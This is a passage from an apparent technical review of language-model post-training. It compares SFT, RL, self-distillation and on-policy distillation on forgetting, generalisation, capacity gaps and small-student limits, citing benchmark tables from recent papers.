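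A further experiment shows that RL is not needed to limit forgetting. On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's answers and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The ordinary SFT loss therefore causes little forgetting when the training text is close to what the model would already write.

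On the chemistry questions, RL forgot less than SFT because the model wrote the text it learned from during training, not because it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. A version of RL that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from fixed sets of right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

### How fresh the model's own text must be

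Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* using different tests. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three skills, then measured the gain on that skill and the average drop across the other skills and tests of mathematics and safety. Their SFT examples were correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler form of RL that, unlike GRPO, does not compare each answer with the rest of its group.

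Each cell shows the gain on the trained skill, followed by the average loss elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
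| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT caused more forgetting in every case. GRPO did about as well without its usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, except when Llama was trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little, which suggests that GRPO's group comparison doesn't explain the low forgetting either. That evidence is weaker, because the models sometimes learned so little from REINFORCE that it had less opportunity to cause forgetting.

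Chen and colleagues then varied how recently the model had written its training text. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused substantial forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new skill matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT.

This result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which suggests that the starting model's own correct answers should be the safest training text. One reason may be that SFT trains on a fixed sample of those answers rather than on the model's whole distribution, and a model that trains on the same sample twice at a high learning rate can fit it too closely. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. The advantage of fresh text is therefore better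 established than the reason for it.

None of this shows that RL generalises. Training with GRPO on Countdown raised the two models' scores on that game by 60 and 29 points. They kept their old skills but barely improved at them, with their average on everything else rising by half a point or less. Ren and colleagues' SFT model, by contrast, learned Countdown from long solutions and improved at graduate science while getting slightly worse at following instructions. Whether a model forgets is therefore a separate question from whether it generalises.

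### Turning someone else's answers into the model's own text

RL needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Like SFT, it needs only example answers, but it trains the model on its own text.

The student and the teacher are copies of the same model. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees an example answer and is prompted to use it as a guide. The student is then trained by on-policy distillation from the teacher. It learns to answer as the model would after seeing the example, without having to copy the example's wording.

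The method works only if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. On a test of using software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% as the teacher, with an example answer in its prompt. The 100% is not surprising, because the prompt contained a correct answer. The teacher's reasoning is better evidence. The researchers read 50 of its chains of thought and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for the SFT model.

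Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence. With SDFT, the model kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, whereas with SFT, its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began. They also report that SDFT gave higher accuracy than SFT on the new tasks and on out-of-distribution tests.

SDFT and SFT used the same example answers, so SDFT's advantage can't come from better information. But SDFT changes both the source of the training text and the objective. It matches probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while SFT gives one target token per position. The comparison therefore can't show which change contributed more. *RL's Razor*, from the same lead author, gives clearer evidence about the effect of the text because its labelling experiment changed nothing else.

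Theoretical work distinguishes learning a new task from retaining old ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT when a model has only one task to learn. *iSDFT* (2026) adds that even SDFT heavily favours learning the new task over preserving old ones, because it treats the teacher's probabilities as the full target to match, not just as a direction in which to move.

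### Matching SFT to the rollouts that RL uses

Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test of generalisation, keeping the SFT loss while varying the source and amount of the training text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on twelve other benchmarks covering subjects such as science, planning, medicine and common sense. RL raised the average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8.

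Each of the two SFT datasets had one correct answer per problem. One dataset's answers came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and the other's came from the model that RL had produced from Qwen2.5-7B. Training on either dataset brought mathematics scores close to or above RL's, but the RL-trained model's answers gave better results on the other benchmarks, with an average of 38.7 against 34.9 for Qwen3-14B's. A mixture with 30% of its answers from Qwen3-14B did better still, at 40.1.

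SFT with one answer per problem trains on much less text than RL, which generated eight rollouts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT datasets in stages. Training on 39,623 correct rollouts, as many as RL had found, brought SFT's performance to slightly below RL's on the twelve benchmarks. They then added 98,641 rollouts with wrong final answers to match RL's total number of rollouts.

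| Author of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | 138,264 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the RL-trained model's answers, SFT matched RL's 43.8. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but chance could produce a lead that small, since each average has a standard error of about 0.4. Hou and colleagues also tried several mixtures and trained each model only once, so they can fairly claim that SFT matched RL, but not that it outperformed RL. The two tied again on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best mixture, this time half from each source, scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

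The gap between SFT and RL closed only when most of the training text came from the RL-trained model. With answers from Qwen3-14B alone, nine times as much text added less than two points. This second result is more relevant to a developer distilling from a stronger model, and it suggests that more text does not make up for a teacher whose answers are far from the student's own. Creating the better dataset also requires running RL first, so SFT matched RL here by training on the RL-trained model's answers.

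Training on wrong answers did no harm. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4. This may be because the reasoning in the wrong rollouts was mostly correct. Hou and colleagues had two larger models check samples of it, and one judged it mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%.

They also checked whether the larger datasets helped simply by providing more training. With the same compute, repeating a smaller set gave worse results than training once on many different rollouts. Ren and colleagues instead found that repeating a few solutions was better. Solution length may explain the disagreement, because the student needed several passes to learn Ren and colleagues' long chains of thought at all.

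### Scores that depend on the answer format

Some of the differences between Hou and colleagues' models are too large to reflect reasoning ability. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model that learned from Qwen3-14B only 1.1%. As with some of Huan and colleagues' results, a score so far below chance suggests that the model gave answers the scoring program could not read.

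The original model's scores support the same conclusion. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 45.0 on MMLU-Pro for the same base model, almost exactly what Hou and colleagues measured after RL. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it lists 70.4, while Hou and colleagues measured 10.9 before RL and 42.9 after. The base model evidently had much of this ability before RL and scored higher when the prompts suited it.

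A likely cause is that the usual scoring program for MMLU-Pro searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. In their mathematics prompts, Hou and colleagues instead asked the model to put its final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical notation. A model that keeps boxing its answers could get every question right and still score zero. On ARC, PIQA and HEAD-QA, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so it needs no written answer. RL hardly changed those scores, and SFT changed them by a few points at most. However, these tests don't let the model reason before answering, so they could miss a real improvement.

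Leaving out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ changes the comparison considerably. The right-hand column averages the other ten scores that Hou and colleagues list.

| Model | All twelve benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

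On these ten benchmarks, SFT with the mixture already matched RL when SFT used a single answer per problem. The lead of the RL-trained model's answers over Qwen3-14B's also shrank, from 3.8 points to 1.5. Much of the gap that the larger datasets closed may therefore have been a difference in answer format. That would be closer to the instruction-following damage that Huan and colleagues saw than to a failure to reason in new subjects.

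### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think more text helps because it includes more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each rollout, then consolidated the labels into 138 methods, such as proof by contradiction, parity arguments and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and many were rare. With one answer per problem from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times, compared with 132 when there were eight answers per problem.

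Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro. To test whether the training text caused this, Hou and colleagues trained another model on rollouts that used only the common methods. This model used rare methods in 455 MMLU-Pro answers, 40 of them correct. The model trained on the full range of methods used rare ones in 550 answers, 108 of them correct.

The experiment supports the claim that models pick up rare methods from their training text, but those methods can explain only a small part of the improvement. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct answers would raise the score by roughly half a percentage point. Problems with the answer format may also have affected which answers counted as correct.

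Hou and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about a much simpler model, a single attention layer (the component that lets a language model draw on particular earlier words). Each question has $K$ correct answers, which represent different methods, and the training prompts contain clues to all of them. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the others are rare, while RL rewards every correct answer equally. After one training step, the SFT and RL models both answer nearly all the training questions correctly, but the RL model spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ answers, while the SFT model favours the common one.

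Each test question contains a clue to only one answer, so only that answer is correct. RL's error is at most of the order of $1/K^3$, whichever answer is correct. SFT does equally well if the correct answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to the question. If its share was $1/K$ or less, SFT is right at most half the time. With 100 possible answers ($K = 100$), those thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, though the theorem strictly applies only when $K$ is very large.

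The theorem gives precise conditions under which SFT memorises or generalises, but its assumptions make the task easy for RL. The simple model starts out knowing which clue goes with which answer, and its RL training counts every correct answer, including those that a real model would almost never sample. The thresholds also depend on a method's share of the examples, not the number of times it appears. Sampling more rollouts per problem from the same model can include methods that a single rollout would miss, but it doesn't change a rare method's average share. The theorem therefore supports selecting examples to give rare methods a larger share more directly than it supports collecting more text.

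## What a student learns from its teacher's written answers

A stronger model's answers did little for Hou and colleagues' student outside mathematics, but DeepSeek's researchers showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a student can learn a great deal from written answers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science questions. They trained a second copy with only SFT, on 800,000 examples they had generated with R1.

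| Benchmark | RL on the 32B model | SFT on R1's answers | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy did better than the RL-trained copy on every benchmark. It also led on AIME, 83.3% to 60.0%, when the researchers took each model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. The RL run still brought the base model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.

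The comparison doesn't count the training that went into the teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned to reason largely through RL, so the distilled copy learned from the results of a much larger RL run than the other copy did. The benchmarks also cover subjects both copies had trained on, so they can't show how well either would perform if a rule changed.

Distillation had a bigger advantage with smaller models. When DeepSeek tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model early in the project, the model's answers grew longer and more repetitive, but it didn't get meaningfully better at AIME problems. An RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, reached 22.3%, but DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%.

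DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, while RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still give worse results. But they added that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL, which their experiments didn't test. They also expected RL after distillation to improve the students substantially, but left that for others to try.

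### What a few hundred examples can change

Unlike eight hundred thousand examples, a few hundred can't contain a lot of new mathematics, but they can still improve a student's reasoning. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train a base model on fewer than 920 examples. The student outperformed both the base model and "zero-RL" models, which are trained with RL directly from a base model.

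The student also used logical connectors and phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud much more often than the other models did. Hu and colleagues attribute its success to two habits that became more frequent, which roughly amount to trying a problem from several angles and keeping track of how the attempt is going.

The new vocabulary could be a by-product of better reasoning or a mere imitation of it. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same study, describes a test in which the researchers prevented the student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". The student's scores fell, but remained well above the base model's and about level with the zero-RL model's.

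The student had therefore learned more than a set of words, though the test can't measure how much more. A model that can't write "wait" may express the same doubt in other words, so the test could understate the importance of doubting. It could also overstate that importance, because blocking common words such as "but" may disrupt sentences that have nothing to do with changing course.

These results fit Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

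### Tracing a student's sentences to their source

A student might reason like its teacher on problems similar to those in training but return to its earlier way of reasoning on new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*. They had a distilled student answer new problems, then split its answers into sentences. They calculated how probable each sentence was, given the text before it, under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation.

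A long sentence has a lower total probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $p_k$ is the probability of the token at position $k$. They then sorted the sentences into four types. The probabilities in the table are invented examples.

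| Type | Rule | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities are within 0.1 of one another | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Teacher | The teacher's is clearly higher than the original student's | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Student | The original student's is clearly higher than the teacher's | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Boosted | The teacher's and original student's are close, but distillation changed the student's | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

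The researchers set the threshold for "clearly higher" between 0.05 and 0.2 for each model and benchmark, choosing the value that best separated the types. A "teacher" sentence is one that the teacher was considerably more likely to write than the original student, though the student may have been able to write it too.

Liu, Yan and colleagues applied the method to two students of R1 models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and to LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from only 800 examples. The test problems came from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. On average, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the students' sentences. The researchers give no overall figure for teacher sentences alone, but their plot shows that the share was highest near the beginning of an answer, where the students were often analysing the question and planning.

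In the two smaller students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones on both benchmarks, while boosted sentences were more common in incorrect answers. LIMO-v2's correct answers, by contrast, had more teacher sentences only in the early stages and more boosted sentences later. Distillation thus seems to strengthen some of a student's existing behaviours that don't help it, at least in smaller models.

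The link with correctness doesn't prove that the teacher's sentences caused the correct answers, because a student is more likely to answer easier problems correctly and may also find it easier to follow its teacher on them. One result suggests the method can also overstate how much came from the teacher. After about 4,000 tokens, the method quickly began attributing most of the 7-billion-parameter student's sentences to the teacher. The student's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens effectively, so it would probably assign a low probability to almost any sensible sentence after that point.

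Two checks support the method. When Liu, Yan and colleagues analysed a student of R1 as though its teacher had been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, few sentences counted as teacher sentences. They also trained new students on the teacher's answer to each question that contained the most teacher sentences. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised average mathematics scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing answers at random. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the score rose from 56.2 to 58.7. But choosing the longest answer gave 57.9, so most of that gain may have come from length.

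Students apply their teacher's way of working to problems they have not seen, so they are generalising rather than copying. They don't necessarily learn all of their teacher's method, though. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* that distillation can make a student more accurate without preserving the structure of its teacher's reasoning.

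### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

A better teacher produces a better student, but only up to a point. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured where that point lies by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students learned from the teacher's probabilities during pre-training, not from written answers, so the figures don't apply directly to SFT. The experiments are still the most systematic evidence on how a teacher's strength affects its student.

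They measured each model by its loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better predictions. The formula that they fitted to the results is

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,\big(1+r^{1/f_1}\big)^{-c_1 f_1}\,\big(A\,N_S^{-\alpha}+B\,D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. The ratio $r = L_T/(d_1\widetilde{L}_S)$ compares $L_T$ with $\widetilde{L}_S$, and the other symbols are positive constants.

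The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket shrinks the gap for a student that is larger or trains on more text. The two factors before it widen the gap as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose a better teacher lowers $L_T$ from 2.5 to 2.3 but widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.60 to 2.65. Busbridge and colleagues observed such reversals, which researchers call the capacity gap.

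An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for long and a larger one trained for less produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The best teacher also depends on how much text the student will train on, since that affects how well the student can imitate the teacher.

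The formula always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher, because every factor in the gap is positive. In some of the experiments, however, the student did better than the teacher. The formula therefore describes the usual case well (its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses), but it does not prove that a student can never outperform its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even small, undertrained teachers can improve larger students if the students also learn from ordinary text.

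Distillation also loses its advantage over ordinary pre-training when there is enough text or compute. Students trained without a teacher then did at least as well, although larger students needed more compute to reach that point. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, Busbridge and colleagues recommend using all the compute to train the student directly. A developer with access to someone else's teacher does not need to train one, which helps explain why distilling a competitor's model is attractive.

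### Small students and long reasoning

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar pattern with written answers. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview with short reasoning from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and solutions from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with solutions from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

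| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
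| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short reasoning, while all the larger ones learned more from long reasoning. The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference was less than a point. Each student answered each problem once, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by almost 0.7 points.

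Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students struggle with long reasoning partly because they lack the background knowledge to follow it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialising in mathematics had much less trouble than a general model of the same size. The amount of training could matter too. Li, Yue and colleagues' students saw 7,500 solutions twice, whereas DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which became good at mathematics, trained on 800,000 examples. But more training doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues' smallest model got no better at mathematics even after eight epochs.

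Small students benefited from some long reasoning when it was mixed with short reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one part long reasoning to four parts short, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

### Errors in the teacher's probabilities

A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities, but some of the information in them is misleading. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with students of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. They report that distillation can leave students confidently stating falsehoods, failing to correct themselves or producing poor text in places.

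One problem with comparing teacher and student over the whole vocabulary is noise. A model gives words such as "a" and "the" a little probability almost everywhere, even where they make no sense. When Zhan and colleagues made this comparison, disagreements about these tiny probabilities made up much of the total difference, so much of a student's training could go into matching them.

Developers face another problem when they try to minimise reverse KL, the mode-seeking measure, on text the teacher wrote. They have to weight each answer by the ratio of the student's probability of writing it to the teacher's, and for a long answer that weight can be almost zero or enormous. Some of the resulting estimates were around 100 billion and others were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. SFT on written answers avoids both problems because it needs neither the weights nor the teacher's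 probabilities for other words.

The most serious problem is that the teacher can be wrong. Zhan and colleagues had students write several answers to each question, then used the teacher's probabilities to compare correct and incorrect ones. On mathematics, the Gemma teachers favoured the incorrect answer in 22% to 27% of cases and the Qwen teachers in 35% to 39%. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, the figure was 60% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and 66% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The measure sums differences over all tokens, so answer length could also affect it. When students train on the teacher's written answers instead, rejection sampling can remove the incorrect ones.

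The same researchers used RL to make teachers easier or harder to learn from. They rewarded each teacher for good answers and added a reward for writing either more or less like the student. Training teachers to write more like the student produced better students than ordinary distillation did. When teachers learned to write less like the student, they kept their own scores, but their students' performance collapsed. A teacher's owner may therefore partly control how far distillation can take a student.

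### When the teacher's probabilities help

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, measured what a teacher's probabilities add to plain SFT. They used Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,000 instructions with answers. The teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on the same examples as the students. Half of the distillation used the dataset's answers and half used the student's own text, so the method was partly on-policy. Each cell shows the average score on five benchmarks, first after SFT alone and then with distillation.

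| Training examples | 1B student | 3B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 / 18.0 | 26.9 / 29.3 | 42.6 / 44.7 |
| 40,000 | 23.3 / 24.6 | 34.6 / 35.7 | 46.3 / 46.9 |
| 150,000 | 24.9 / 26.3 | 39.1 / 38.9 | 50.6 / 49.8 |
| 939,000 | 28.6 / 29.5 | 40.7 / 40.8 | 51.6 / 51.5 |

Distillation helped most when examples were scarce and made almost no difference to the two larger students when they had the full dataset. The paper reports gains of up to 5 points, but the largest in its detailed results is 2.4. Even that may overstate the benefit of distillation, because the distilled students had the same SFT as the others and then trained further.

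Replacing the dataset's answers with answers the teacher wrote didn't help either. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 50.5 after training on five of the teacher's answers per instruction, and 51.6 after SFT on the original answers. Liu, Ma and colleagues infer that a student with enough examples can learn most of what the teacher knows directly from the data. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the teacher scored 66.4, almost 15 points more than the student trained on the original answers.

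When the researchers switched to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a teacher with much broader training, the same student gained about 4 points on average, even with the full dataset. The better explanation seems to be that the student could still improve, but the first teacher had little to offer that was both missing from the data and possible for the student to learn. Li, Zuo and colleagues similarly report that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

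Written answers can provide that new material too. Liu, Ma and colleagues had only about 1,100 training examples for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. SFT on these left the 1-billion-parameter student at 26.7%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and distillation on the same questions raised it to 38.1%. The researchers then had 70-billion-parameter models write 100,000 similar questions and answer them. After SFT on those answers and then distillation on the original examples, the smaller student scored 70.3%. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 78.0% with plain SFT and 85.7% with this two-stage training, while the teacher scored 91.4%.

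## What changes when the teacher corrects the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so when it writes its own answers, one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. On average, it spends 48 tokens off course in a 1,000-token answer and 187 in a 2,000-token answer, which is close to the quadrupling in Ross and colleagues' worst case. If the student got back on course ten tokens after each mistake, the averages would be about 1 and 2.

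Thinking Machines compare training on a teacher's answers to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. They compare RL to playing games and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade every move in the student's own games.

### How on-policy distillation works

The idea of correcting a learner's own attempts is older than large language models. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm, an expert assesses the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those assessments. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how two groups later applied the idea to language models. Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM minimised reverse KL on text the student wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues proposed a more general method in which the teacher supervises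 each token of that text.

Thinking Machines published a simple version in 2025. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the teacher computes the probability $q_t$ that it would have given each token in those answers. This takes only one pass through the text because the teacher doesn't generate any. Each token's score is the log-ratio $A_t = \log(q_t/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the student's probability for that token. An RL update raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

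Suppose the student continues with "add" 80% of the time and "multiply" 20%, while the teacher's probabilities are 40% and 60%. "Add" scores −0.69 and "multiply" scores +1.10. The student's average score is −0.33, which is the negative of the reverse KL at that position, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL.

In this version, a token's score does not depend on what the student writes afterwards, so training can use unfinished answers. RL with a checker needs a final answer.

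On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cite Alibaba's results for a Qwen3 student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT on a teacher's answers. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, on-policy distillation took a student from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. By extrapolating the SFT result, they estimate that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

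Thinking Machines also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and used the trained model to teach the original. The student roughly matched its teacher on AIME after training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem about finding a limit. One problem can't cover much competition mathematics, so the student must have learned a more general way of working. But it had relatively little to learn, because its teacher had started as the same model.

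According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many companies now use RL to train separate expert models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then use the method to distil them into one model of the same size. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 this way, and NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These companies mainly want to combine skills, whereas a developer with a small student wants to know how much of a larger model's ability it can learn.

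### Two ceilings in mathematics

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this by distilling Qwen3-8B into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, using the token scores described above. In non-thinking mode, the models answered directly, and the students started as base models. In thinking mode, the models reasoned at length before answering, so the students first learned the format through SFT, either on short solutions from elsewhere or on the teacher's own.

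The researchers tested each student on competition problems from AIME 2026 and AMC23 and on 200 school problems, sampling 32 or 48 answers per problem. The table gives average percentages for non-thinking mode and for thinking mode after SFT on the short solutions. Pass@n is the share of problems a student solved in at least one sample.

| Student | Pass@1 before | Pass@n before | Pass@1 after | Pass@n after | Pass@1 after, as share of teacher's |
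|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, non-thinking | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 79.1 | 92 |
| 1.7B, non-thinking | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 74 |
| 0.6B, non-thinking | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.3 | 55 |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.5 | 76 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 46 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 | 34 |

The researchers conclude that a student's pass@n before distillation and its teacher's score both limit how well it can do afterwards. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and benchmark, pass@1 after distillation stayed below pass@n before it. Smaller students ended up further below the teacher's score.

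The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence for the first ceiling than it appears. The non-thinking teacher's pass@1 was 59.5%, less than the average pass@n of the two larger students before training, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have stayed under their ceiling. Thinking mode is a more demanding test because the teacher scored 85.7%, well above any student's pass@n before training.

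Changes in pass@n are better evidence. Average pass@n changed by about ten points or less for every student in the table, and it fell for the two smaller students in thinking mode. Problems that a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of its gain in pass@1. On-policy distillation thus mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. There were two large exceptions. In thinking mode, the 4-billion-parameter student's pass@n on AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, rose from 40% to 70% (12 problems to 21). In non-thinking mode, the smallest student's pass@n on the school problems rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, which the researchers attributed to the student learning to write down its answers.

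### Why small students stopped finishing

In thinking mode, a model has to end its reasoning with a marker before it answers. Early in training, the students largely stopped writing the marker. Between the first five steps and the next five, the share of responses that included it fell from 58% to 11% for the smallest student and from 62% to 21% for the largest.

The teacher's probabilities help explain why. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave the end-of-reasoning marker a high probability too, between 67% and 98% depending on the student. But in a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability for the marker never rose above about 1 in 10 million. Training on these scores could preserve the stops a student already made, but it could do almost nothing to teach a rambling student to stop.

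Distillation also removed existing stops, mostly those that followed a wrong answer. Before distillation, 52% of the largest student's stops came with a correct answer, compared with 13% for the middle student and 4% for the smallest. The smallest student therefore had few stops to keep, and by late in training it ended its reasoning in only 2% of responses.

The length limit alone can't account for this. In a check on Alibaba's own instruction-trained 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculated that if every response had simply become longer, the share of all responses that stopped with a correct answer would have fallen from 30.5% to 22.9%. The share was actually 31.1%, while most of the stops with wrong answers disappeared.

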